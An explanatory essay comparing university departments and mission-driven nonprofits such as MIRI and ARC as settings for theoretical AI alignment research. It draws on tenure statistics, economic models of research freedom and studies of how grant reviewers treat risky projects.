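# University departments and dedicated nonprofits as homes for theoretical alignment research

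## What theoretical alignment research is and where it is done

Theoretical alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, mainly through definitions, proofs and arguments rather than experiments on large models. It draws on mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Some researchers work in university departments. Others work at dedicated nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where nobody has to publish in journals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A few work alone on grants. Researchers choosing a job, and the donors and public agencies that fund the work, have to decide which setting suits it better, and the answer depends partly on the kind of theory.

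### Three research programmes

Agent foundations is the study of what a goal-directed reasoner is and how it should reason about itself, its own logic and other agents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme for MIRI and explained its purpose with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued that no mere machine could play chess, because its moves do not follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. Poe lacked the idea of a game tree, which lays out every possible move and reply to the end of the game and is then worked through backwards. Claude Shannon described chess in these terms in 1950. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical chess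 program should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable account of general intelligence. They did not think testing could replace it, because a system more intelligent than its testers might find strategies that none of them had imagined.

The same authors kept to "uncrowded" topics, which ordinary AI research might never solve. They considered program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community already studied it. A programme that selects its problems this way will tend not to fit into any existing department.

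Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to derive guarantees of alignment from a mathematical theory of learning agents, meaning systems that build models of the world from what they observe and use them to plan towards goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy compares the value of such a theory to that of thermodynamics, since people who understand heat, work and entropy reason better about engine design even without calculating anything. The larger hope is for proofs like those in cryptography, which hold only under their assumptions. A provably secure protocol, for example, does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy still prefers checking stated assumptions to trusting a series of informal steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption. Much of the agenda's vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory, an established branch of computer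 science in which researchers prove how well and how fast algorithms can learn from data, so members of a computer science department could at least recognise the form of the results.

ARC's programme is to develop heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. They are weaker than proofs, but let one estimate the network's behaviour without running it on samples. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, gives the example of billiard balls in *Returning to ARC*. Someone simulates balls bouncing around a table, expects them to spread out evenly, and finds more of them on one side. In essentially every such case, Christiano writes, people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough for their calculations to agree roughly with the simulation. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. Christiano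 can give GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, a batch of mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but he cannot work out the rate from the network's internal arithmetic. This matters for safety because a model might do something catastrophic so rarely that no practical number of trial runs would include an instance. An estimate made from the model's weights, the numbers set by training, would not depend on seeing one.

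### How a department works for a researcher

University departments advertise posts in a particular field, such as machine learning or logic, and a committee from that field judges the candidates by their papers and by letters from other specialists. An alignment theorist therefore usually applies under another field, such as learning theory, logic or philosophy of mind.

In the United States, a new professor on the tenure track serves a period of probation. The standard terms come from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), whose *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* limits probation to seven years. After that, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or, in extraordinary circumstances, because of a financial emergency. Professors, including those on probation, should have "full freedom in research and in the publication of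 the results" so long as they perform their other duties adequately. But the tenure decision usually depends on published research, so a junior professor has good reason to put off an unfashionable question until after tenure.

Practice follows the 1940 terms fairly closely. The AAUP (2022) sent a questionnaire to the chief academic officers of 515 four-year institutions with a tenure system, and just over half replied. Probation lasted 5.7 years on average, with the review at around the sixth year. About 18 per cent of institutions, and 39 per cent of large ones, had made their tenure standards stricter in the previous five years, most often the standards for research. At about 27 per cent of these institutions, a review after tenure can still end in dismissal.

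Most American academics do not have tenure. Glenn Colby found in *Data Snapshot* that about 32 per cent of faculty held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in autumn 2023, down from 53 per cent in 1987. Even at the most research-intensive universities, about 51 per cent were on contracts that cannot lead to tenure. Comparing tenured professors with nonprofit employees therefore considers only the better-placed minority of academics.

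A professor also teaches and sits on committees. She applies for grants to pay for her research, and other specialists usually referee the applications. The university takes overheads, either a share of the grant or a charge on top of it, to help pay for buildings and administration. She also supervises doctoral students, who spend several years learning to do research while doing a good deal of hers, and leave with a degree that employers everywhere recognise.

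### How a mission-driven nonprofit works

A mission-driven nonprofit is funded by donations and chooses research that serves a stated goal, in this case the safety of advanced AI. Its board is legally responsible for the organisation and appoints a director, who can quickly start, redirect or close a programme. A tenured professor could drop a failing programme just as quickly, but no one could make her do it. ARC expects to keep working on theoretical problems like its current ones until it either grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about solving them. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the organisation refocused its work on a more concrete goal, beating random sampling at understanding what a network will output, and then made its fastest progress since at least 2022. Christiano now thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant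 chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

A nonprofit can dismiss its staff, and it relies on a small number of donors who can stop funding it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that American federal agencies have had little appetite for alignment research and that most organisations in the area turn to philanthropists worried about advanced AI. The largest of these, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), had by then given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Some of that money went to universities, so some university research also depends on this donor, though a professor whose grant runs out normally still has a salary.

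A nonprofit of this kind does not teach courses or award degrees. It can take on interns and train junior staff, but they do not earn doctorates there.

### Why theory is a special case

The usual reasons for doing AI safety research outside a university are money, access and speed. According to the publication Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 required upwards of 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that own the best models also keep them closed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they must join a company to work on such models.

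Little of this applies to theory. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems for which no working system yet existed, so they had nothing to run. ARC rejects an algorithm as soon as anyone can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, which rules out most candidates before anyone implements them. ARC concedes that this method may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Even ARC's numerical work has needed only modest resources. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Its method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input, and it clearly outperforms sampling for wide networks. Random networks need no training, so a university group could make as many as it liked.

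This advantage may not last. Christiano is recruiting an "automation lead" for ARC, whose duties include securing access to models and computing power, because language models can do a growing part of the organisation's technical work. If theorists start to rely on AI assistance at that scale, the old argument about resources will apply to them too.

The argument from speed applies to theorists as well as experimenters. Jacob Hilton of ARC told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Six years of probation before tenure will seem long to anyone who thinks this.

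Theoretical results come slowly, and experiments seldom show whether the definitions behind them capture what will make a future system safe. A referee can check a proof, but that doesn't settle this question, and Kosoy says that confirming the assumptions may take knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. ARC's work is easier to test than most, since anyone can compare its estimates with a network's measured behaviour, but a good estimate for a random network is still a long way from a safer language model. Funders must therefore support theory for years on the strength of somebody's judgement, and university departments and dedicated nonprofits differ mainly in whose judgement that is.

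### Points of comparison

Five differences between departments and nonprofits bear on work of this kind.

- Job security: how long a researcher can count on a salary while a programme produces little. Tenure provides a great deal of it, but late and to a minority.
- Publication pressure: the need to place papers in recognised journals or conferences in order to get a job, a promotion or a grant.
- Training: whether newcomers get sustained supervision, and whether they come away with a qualification that is worth something elsewhere.
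- Legibility: how easily outsiders, such as referees, funders and other fields, can tell whether a piece of work is good.
- Protection from disciplinary norms: how far a researcher can depart from a field's shared standards for a good question, a sufficient argument or a publishable result, and keep her position.

Pressure to publish burdens researchers, but it also leads them to produce peer-reviewed papers, which give people who cannot judge the work themselves some evidence of its quality.

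The typical problem in university departments is disciplinary drift, in which researchers gradually replace the alignment question with a nearby one that their discipline rewards. The typical problem in nonprofits is insularity, in which a group relies only on its own members to judge its work and so misses errors and earlier work elsewhere. Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia give for not publishing in machine learning venues, and one was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. An academic subfield with its own journals can also be insular, and a nonprofit can drift towards whatever its donors find exciting.

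### The two standard positions

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the replies to it present both sides of the argument. The post argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field, even though academia is bureaucratic, slow and too fond of credentials. According to the post, writing papers for review forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them the feedback that a young field lacks. Universities also have experienced mentors, and the rest of the world looks to them to tell knowledge from quackery. On this view, the vagueness of alignment problems keeps many able scientists away, and the remedy is to define subproblems that they can work on.

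In the replies, a commenter named Simon argues that people who must publish will choose work they can do with current machine learning systems and subproblems they can finish quickly, when the field needs a few people to build a deep understanding of the central difficulties. Lukas thinks that progress in a field without settled methods tends to come from one person or a small group in constant conversation, and seldom from many people working through a list of simplified problems. Steven doubts that money alone would change what departments do. He suspects that a university with a newly endowed chair in AI safety would spend the money on its professors' existing work and add the term "AI safety" to its press releases. He would rather fund a particular professor's project on its merits.

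Neither side offers measurements, and their examples are weak. One reply cites Kosoy and MIRI as making more progress outside academia than anyone within it, but that claim is what is in dispute. The post's author cites Shannon as someone who made breakthroughs in an academic way, but Shannon was working at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. The author and Steven agree that people should choose where to work project by project, according to the research and their own circumstances.

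The author and Lukas still disagree about whether anyone can divide alignment into well-defined pieces before understanding the whole. The author expects understanding to come from detailed work on the pieces. Lukas replies that anyone who could divide the problem correctly might already have solved the hardest part. The answer may differ between problems within a single programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that the task of extending its estimates to new kinds of computation is "great for parcelling out to academics", each of whom could take a class of functions they know well. He says the problem of handling real-world data requires too much background, for now, to hand to anyone outside ARC.

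## An economic model of who should choose the research question

A tenured professor picks her own research question, while a nonprofit's director can tell the staff what to work on. Economists have studied a similar choice between universities and companies. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) asked at what point a firm should take over a line of research that began in a university. The traditional case for publicly funding basic research is that a firm cannot capture all the benefits of a discovery that others can use. Aghion and his coauthors point out that this explains why somebody should subsidise the research, but not why it should happen in a university instead of a subsidised company. They therefore assume that a firm can fully own an idea at any stage, and look only at who controls the work.

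### The model

In the model, a line of research starts from an idea and passes through a fixed number of stages. It is worth V if every stage succeeds and nothing otherwise. At each stage a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which carries the idea to the next stage with probability p, or an "alternative" strategy, which never does. She prefers the practical strategy with probability α, but she learns her preference only after studying the idea, so neither she nor her employer knows it when she takes the job.

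The scientist could earn R in another profession, and she will do research for R if she can always follow her preference. She needs an extra z to work against it. A firm's owner cannot credibly promise to let her choose, because once the work begins the owner profits from insisting on the practical strategy, for instance by buying only the equipment it needs. The scientist expects this and asks for a wage of R + (1 − α)z. A university pays only R, because it has committed to letting her choose.

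Let Π stand for the value of reaching the next stage, or V at the last stage. The expected payoffs are then:

- Direction: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- Freedom: αpΠ − R

Directing the scientist yields (1 − α)(pΠ − z) more than letting the scientist choose, so direction is better exactly when **pΠ > z**. The chance α doesn't affect this condition because direction only matters when the scientist would have chosen the alternative strategy, and in those cases it gains pΠ and costs z.

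Π is smaller at earlier stages because more can still go wrong and more wages remain to be paid. If pΠ is below z at one stage, it is also below z at every earlier stage. So if researchers should have freedom at any stage, they should have it at the start of a line of research. This holds even if some stages are much harder than others, because a high chance of failure at a stage also lowers the value of reaching that stage.

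Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter, and the firm wants every scientist on the task. At the first stage, if the nine later stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success is worth only about $10 million. Paying a scientist $100,000 instead of $200,000 may then justify the risk that she works on something else.

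### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there are four stages, with V = 100, p = 0.5, α = 0.6, R = 1 and z = 8. A scientist under direction asks for 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2. We solve the model by backward induction, finding the better arrangement at the last stage and using its payoff as the value of reaching that stage. At stage 4, direction yields 0.5 × 100 − 4.2 = 45.8 and freedom yields 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 29. Reaching stage 4 is therefore worth 45.8, and the same calculation gives the values of the earlier stages.

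| Stage | pΠ (compare with z = 8) | Payoff from direction | Payoff from freedom | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 29.0 | Direction |
| 3 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 12.7 | Direction |
| 2 | 9.35 | 5.15 | 4.61 | Direction |
| 1 | 2.58 | −1.63 | 0.55 | Freedom |

A firm would lose about 1.6 by starting this research, so it would never start. A university that kept the research through all four stages would lose about 0.6. The research makes a gain only if a university handles stage 1 and a firm handles the rest. Freedom at stage 1 lowers the chance of eventual success from 6.25 to 3.75 per cent, but the saving in wages more than makes up for it.

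Freedom has a limit too. If the line had one more stage at the beginning, even a free scientist would cost more than her expected contribution. (Readers who check the example against the published paper should use its condition pΠ > z. Its expanded formula for the switching point, as printed, subtracts one wage too many and would put the switch at stage 3.)

### How large the premium has to be

Freedom is useful only where it beats direction, which requires pΠ < z, and covers its own cost, which requires αpΠ > R. Both conditions can hold only if αz > R, which means α must be larger than the free wage divided by the directed wage. In the example that ratio is 1/4.2, or about 0.24, and α is well above it.

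Actual wage differences are much smaller. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, controlled for ability by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Firms that allowed their scientists to publish paid 25 per cent less on average. If scientists would give up only that much pay for freedom, α would have to exceed 0.75. Free scientists would then have to choose the useful strategy more than three-quarters of the time, which seems a lot to expect in a new field.

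Aghion and colleagues concede that differences of this size are perhaps not enormous, but they think the figures understate the value of freedom. The figures come from people weighing offers of both kinds, so they omit scientists who would refuse a directed job at any salary. Firms also have to pay supervisors, whom the basic model leaves out. Both points are reasonable, but the paper quantifies neither.

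The basic model treats the alternative strategy as worthless, but in an extended version it sometimes produces an idea that starts new lines of research. A firm ignores these lines because they are too far from a product, while a university can pursue them. The benefit of directing researchers must then outweigh the loss of these lines as well as z, so the work should stay in the university for longer. There is some indirect evidence for this. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that more open access to genetically engineered mice brought in new researchers and more diverse research paths, but it studied access to materials and did not test who should choose the question.

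### A nonprofit whose staff share its mission

The paper argues for academic freedom without addressing who should fund it. *Why Academic Freedom?* (Foss 2010) criticises it for not comparing government-funded research with research at privately funded nonprofit universities. The model also does not cover a nonprofit like ARC, which has neither shareholders nor a binding promise to let its staff choose their problems. Applying the model to such an organisation means extending it, so the conclusions below are not results from the original paper.

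The obvious difference between a department and a nonprofit is the staff. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* models workers who care about their employer's mission. A worker chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance that a project succeeds, and the employer pays a bonus for success. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the worker has no attractive alternative job. If the worker cares only about money, the best bonus for the employer is 0.3 and the project succeeds with probability 0.3. If the worker also values success at 0.2 for its own sake, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and the probability of success rises to 0.4.

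Their model is about effort, but committed staff probably also mind direction less. A researcher who took the job to make AI safe may be happy to work on whatever would help most. In the worked example, reducing z from 8 to 1 lowers the directed wage to 1.4. Direction then yields about 3.6 at stage 1 and freedom about 2.0, so the director should choose the question from the beginning. The same is true for any z below about 4.

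A high enough value on the final outcome would have the same effect. If V were 200 instead of 100, directed research would be the better choice at all four stages, even with z at 8. Donors who think solving alignment is enormously important therefore have a second reason to prefer directed research, provided the director knows what people should work on.

People who share a goal can still differ on how to reach it. Besley and Ghatak give the example of doctors who disagree about how to treat patients. A theorist who cares a great deal about AI safety might be miserable spending years on an approach she considers hopeless, and her z could be higher than an indifferent employee's. A nonprofit can avoid this by hiring people who already believe in its approach. Besley and Ghatak warn that such matching makes an organisation conservative and makes it harder to change course. It also makes insularity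 more likely.

Committed staff are also more likely to choose the useful strategy without instructions, which in the model means a higher α. If α rises to 0.9 while z stays at 8, freedom remains better at stage 1, but its advantage shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.3 because staff would usually choose the same strategy as the director.

### When the director may be wrong

The basic model assumes that the person in charge knows which strategy is practical. Aghion and colleagues relax this assumption in a later section, where the owner must spend effort to find out and leaves the scientist alone if that effort fails. The owner tries harder as a line of research nears completion, because more is at stake, so firms become more controlling over time. Aghion and colleagues suggest that university administrators hardly try at all, since their pay does not depend on profits, and that this makes the university's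 promise to leave scientists alone credible. The director of a mission-driven nonprofit cares about the result and so has a reason to try, which means that nonprofit status alone does not protect a researcher's freedom.

In alignment theory, a director may not learn much from effort. The field has no agreed method for telling a useful approach from a useless one, and a director can be confident and mistaken, a possibility the paper's version of the model leaves out. Suppose the staff need no premium and the director orders the useful strategy with probability q. Direction yields qpΠ − R and freedom yields αpΠ − R, so direction is better only if q exceeds α. With α at 0.6, the director must be right more than six times in ten. If Lukas, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter, is right about how hard it is to divide up the alignment problem, few directors would meet that standard at the outset.

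An earlier version of the model gives a director's ignorance a larger role. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, consider research with two stages and two possible methods. The scientist knows which method suits the problem. The director does not, although he thinks the first is more likely to be right. If it is, he can improve its chances by interfering, but the scientist dislikes this so much that she would rather use the second method. Because he cannot promise not to interfere, a scientist under his authority always picks the second method, and he learns nothing from her choice. The best he can do is impose the first method and interfere.

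A free scientist uses the right method at stage 1, and a director who takes over at stage 2 can see which method that was. Suppose the right method succeeds half the time at each stage, or 60 per cent of the time with interference, and the wrong one succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Freedom at stage 1 is better unless the director is at least 78 per cent sure of his favoured method. This result doesn't depend on wages, so it would apply even to a nonprofit whose staff asked for no wage premium.

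This argument for freedom depends on the scientist knowing more than the director, which is also open to doubt in a field without agreed methods. If nobody knows the right approach, the better argument is that different people will try different things, but they may not. The published model assumes that scientists at the same stage share the same preference, on the grounds that most of them find some kinds of research more fun. The paper also raises the possibility that rewards based on citations lead to fads.

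The university in the model is more permissive than most real ones. Its scientists face no tenure review and need not impress referees, except in an extension where small rewards nudge them towards practical work. The authors think such rewards can help if they are weak. For an alignment theorist, though, a department's rewards may encourage disciplinary drift, which in the model means a lower α. A tenured professor who needs no grant comes closest to the model's free scientist, while an assistant professor in her fourth year has less freedom.

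### Why exploration requires tolerance of failure

Freedom to choose a risky question is not much use to a researcher who will lose her job if the project fails. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models this problem with a worker who, in each of two periods, can use either a familiar method or an untried one. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be worthless or to work 80 per cent of the time. The new method then has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in the first period. But a worker who tries it, keeps it after a success and returns to the familiar method after a failure can expect 1.02 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 from using the familiar method throughout.

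Paying for early success would push the worker towards the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed in the first period. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for a first-period success by itself, but rewards two successes in a row or a success after a failure. When the new method is especially risky, the contract may even pay for an early failure, since failing is then good evidence that the worker tried something new. The employer has to commit to these terms in advance. Manso finds that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to encourage, and sometimes impossible.

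The effect of job security is less clear. The threat of dismissal discourages people from taking risks, but it also discourages them from doing nothing, and either effect can be larger. *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), a summary of this work from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, nevertheless lists tenure among the arrangements that encourage exploration by protecting people when they fail. A nonprofit can be just as patient if its director and donors want to be, but they can change their minds, and MIRI eventually closed its agent foundations team.

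## What studies of tenure and grants have measured

Researchers have studied whether the kind of patience Manso describes encourages exploration. Some have examined what professors publish before and after tenure. Others have compared grants that allow different amounts of freedom, or checked whether funders renew risky projects as often as safe ones.

### Output before and after tenure

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines for the five years before and the five years after tenure. They searched employment records for about 314,000 faculty at universities that award doctorates for people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor from one year to the next. They used only promotions between 2012 and 2015, to leave time for follow-up and keep the Covid-19 pandemic from distorting the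 results.

Publication rates rose steeply during probation and typically peaked in the year before tenure. The timing depends more on tenure than on experience, since the pattern looks the same for people who got tenure six years after their doctorate and for those who took fourteen. Tripodi and colleagues also looked at graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had not got tenure, had moved to Europe, or had joined American government organisations such as the national laboratories. At two large universities, they compared professors with colleagues whose posts could not lead to tenure. Output changed smoothly in all these comparison groups.

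After tenure, output stayed close to its peak in biology, chemistry and other laboratory disciplines, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Hardly anyone stopped publishing, and a good many professors more than doubled their rate, but most in those five fields published less per year than before. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018), an earlier paper that Tripodi and colleagues cite, also found that economics and finance professors published fewer papers after tenure.

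An alignment theorist probably resembles the mathematicians. Output held up in computer science, but the average there includes many people who run large groups. Tripodi and colleagues found much the same division when they sorted 170 subfields by whether a typical paper had more than three authors. Laboratory heads have students and junior researchers whose careers depend on new papers, which may be why they keep publishing. Someone who proves theorems alone or with one colleague has less of this pressure.

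A fall in professors' output may reflect growth in their other duties rather than less effort. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed professors at about 150 research-intensive American universities and asked how they expected to divide their working week over the next five years. Administrative work increased markedly after tenure. Over the first ten years, the extra time spent on administration, teaching and other duties could account for about 80 per cent of the decline in time for research and fundraising.

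This figure is somewhat uncertain because the survey took place only once. It compares different people at different distances from tenure, and older professors may always have worked differently. Myers and colleagues emailed roughly 131,000 people and only 4,357 completed the survey, although the respondents' publication and grant records were close to those of the whole group. If the figure is roughly right, a theorist who waits for tenure to think freely will have less time to do so than she expected. A nonprofit can spare its researchers some of these duties.

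### Whether tenured professors take more risks

Tripodi and colleagues sorted each professor's papers into topics by shared references. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one, but almost all kept at least one earlier topic. A learning theorist who became interested in alignment would therefore be more likely to add it to her existing work than to switch entirely. Papers on new topics were more often highly cited than papers on old topics from the same years, among the roughly 5,000 professors for whom the comparison was possible.

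Tripodi and colleagues found, though, that highly cited papers generally became rarer after tenure, both in number and as a share of all papers. They counted a paper as highly cited if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its subfield and year. A professor's most cited paper also tended to come before tenure, whereas for researchers outside the tenure system it was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last.

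A paper counted as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers seldom cite together. The share of novel papers tended to rise over the eleven years, while hits became less frequent. Tripodi and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the traditional argument that job security encourages riskier research.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The rise in novelty was gradual, with no obvious break at tenure, so it could come from experience or from having more collaborators. Hits might become rarer simply because professors have less time. Tripodi and colleagues themselves say that the correlation doesn't establish that tenure caused the change.

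The sample also includes only people who got tenure, so it leaves out anyone who spent her probation on a risky question, published little and lost her job. That outcome is the main worry for a junior alignment theorist deciding what to work on, and these data can't show how common it is.

Myers and colleagues asked professors to rate the riskiness of their own research from 0 to 10, and then to rate how risky they thought their peers would consider it. Myers and colleagues averaged the two answers and looked for characteristics that predicted the result, repeating the search on 100 random halves of the sample to see which ones recurred. Three of the strongest predictors were the share of time a professor spent raising money, her willingness to take risks in her personal life, and whether her research was more about generating hypotheses than testing them.

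The survey recorded tenure status, but it is not one of the three strongest predictors. Tenure may still affect risk-taking, but the result suggests that temperament and the need for money deserve at least as much attention. Myers and colleagues offer two explanations for the link with fundraising. Professors who raise part of their own salary may feel that their research is risky because their income depends on it, or ambitious projects may cost more. If the first explanation is right, a theorist with a secure salary and few expenses would avoid much of what other professors mean by risk.

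In the same survey, professors doing applied work reported more willingness to take risks in their personal lives than those doing basic research, and mathematics and physics were towards the basic end of the scale. If alignment theorists are similarly cautious, a secure job may matter more to them than to colleagues who do applied work.

### How risky projects fare at grant renewal

Funders can influence what a professor studies even when her university does not. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme of quick awards, 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) cite this survey in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, but note that surprisingly little evidence exists on whether reviewers penalise risk.

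Azoulay and Greenblatt studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. An NIH grant runs for a fixed period, after which the scientist can compete for another. The study covered 103,164 such periods between 1980 and 2015, of which about 45 per cent led to a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see the applications, so they inferred each project's riskiness from the papers it had already produced. On each of four measures of risk, they compared the safest and riskiest tenths of projects with those in between.

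| Measure of risk | High when | Renewal rate of safest tenth, compared with middle | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth, compared with middle | Gap between riskiest and safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The project's most and least cited papers are far apart | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the project's work but ignore the work it drew on | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points |
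| Pivoting | The scientist combines subjects that are new to her | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | She combines subjects that no one else funded through the same panel is studying | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points |

These figures adjust for the scientist's age, citations and previous funding, among other things. (For disruption, the cut-offs come from all biomedical papers published in the same year, so the groups are not exact tenths of the grants.)

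Riskier projects did worse on every measure, but the large gaps in the last column are between the riskiest and the safest projects. The riskiest projects were only 1.3 to 4.4 points less likely than ordinary ones to win renewal. On all four measures, more than half of the gap exists because the safest projects did better than ordinary ones. A scientist choosing between a risky project and an ordinary one therefore has less to lose than the headline results suggest, though she could gain quite a lot by choosing a very safe one.

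The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They can't distinguish a scientist whom the NIH turned down from one who never reapplied, although they think most people do reapply. The data also exclude projects that never won a first grant, which is one reason they believe the true penalty may be larger.

A funder might also be right to prefer safer projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that reviewers should tolerate risk most where they know least about a project's value, as with newcomers and new subjects. On most measures, however, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists early in their careers or on their first grant. It seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few for a precise estimate. In more novel areas, the penalty was larger for pivoting and standing out,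 with no clear difference on the other two measures. Among grants that won renewal, riskier work led to more citations in patents, but for extreme outcomes this result reversed after adjusting for earlier productivity.

Novel projects, by contrast, were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky projects were less likely to. A project counted as novel if it combined subjects that had first appeared together anywhere in biomedicine within the previous three years. Azoulay and Greenblatt illustrate the difference between novelty and risk with two medical examples. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was new and went against medical opinion, but Marshall could test it directly, and did so by swallowing the bacteria. Judah Folkman's early work on the role of blood vessel growth in cancer was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists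 built on it for more than a decade.

The evidence on novelty is mixed. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), which Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite, evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. But if novelty and risk are as separate as the NIH data suggest, the rise in novelty after tenure is even weaker evidence of whether professors were taking more risks.

Alignment theory would score high on several of these measures. Choosing uncrowded topics, as Soares and Fallenstein prefer, counts as standing out, and a learning theorist who moves into alignment is pivoting. Announcing the move in advance might not help her, because Azoulay and Greenblatt found a similar penalty for pivoting when the original proposal had moved away from the scientist's earlier work. It is unknown whether review panels in mathematics or computer science behave the same way.

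### Longer funding with fewer conditions

Some funders choose scientists and leave the choice of project largely to them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known study of this approach, examined the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research. The institute gives its investigators great freedom to experiment and tolerates early failure. A review on the blog Nintil puts the renewal rate at over 80 per cent and the median length of support at 16 years. Funding for investigators who lose their appointment winds down over two years.

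Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The two groups were not equally accomplished at the start, so the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from age, earlier funding, record of important papers and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This method removes the effect of any constant difference in ability between the groups, but not of a difference in how fast they were already improving.

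In the preferred estimates, appointment increased a scientist's total output by 39 per cent and the number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Appointees also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. These extra failures are important evidence that the funder did more than pick the best people, since selection alone would be less likely to produce them. Appointees' papers also had newer keywords and were cited by a wider range of journals.

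The blogger at Nintil thinks the effect on top papers may be "too good to be true". The investigators already had about 2.3 times as many top papers as the comparison group before their appointment, and the unadjusted ratio was about 2.7 by the end of their careers. A simpler estimate from the original study, which is less sensitive to earlier trends, gives an increase of 43 per cent instead of 96 or 97. For the newness of keywords, the simpler estimate was not statistically significant and the others were tiny.

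The comparison group is also a problem, because the institute interviews candidates and may notice qualities that do not appear in publication records. The statistical model of who would win an appointment explained only about 16 per cent of the variation. The comparison group also published fewer top papers afterwards, possibly because some of its members had been lucky early on and then returned to their normal level. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the possibility that the selection committee was good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new.

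Even if the whole effect is real, it may not extend to many more people. The institute supports around 250 scientists from a small elite, and Azoulay has said it isn't clear how well the model would scale. The appointment also combines money, time and freedom, so a funder can't tell from the results which of them matters.

The NIH runs a similar programme, the Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for five years without asking for a detailed project plan. An evaluation reviewed on the blog Nintil compared 35 recipients from 2004 to 2006 with finalists who missed out, Howard Hughes investigators and holders of ordinary NIH grants. As part of the evaluation, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers. Across all the measures, the blogger ranks the recipients level with the Howard Hughes investigators, followed by the finalists and then the holders of ordinary grants. However,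 the recipients were not chosen at random from the finalists, so some of their advantage may predate the award.

The main argument against such awards is their cost. The same money spent on ordinary NIH grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. The case for a Pioneer Award therefore depends on its best papers being worth much more than average ones. An earlier report found that about 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least in part, with or without other grants. A theorist with a salary could do so even more easily.

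### Applying the findings to alignment theory

Publication rates rise before tenure in all 15 disciplines that Tripodi and colleagues studied, including mathematics, so it would be surprising if alignment theorists on the tenure track were an exception. The post-tenure results are a weaker guide. They don't cover most philosophers, because the study left out philosophy, art and history, where books often count for more than articles in tenure decisions.

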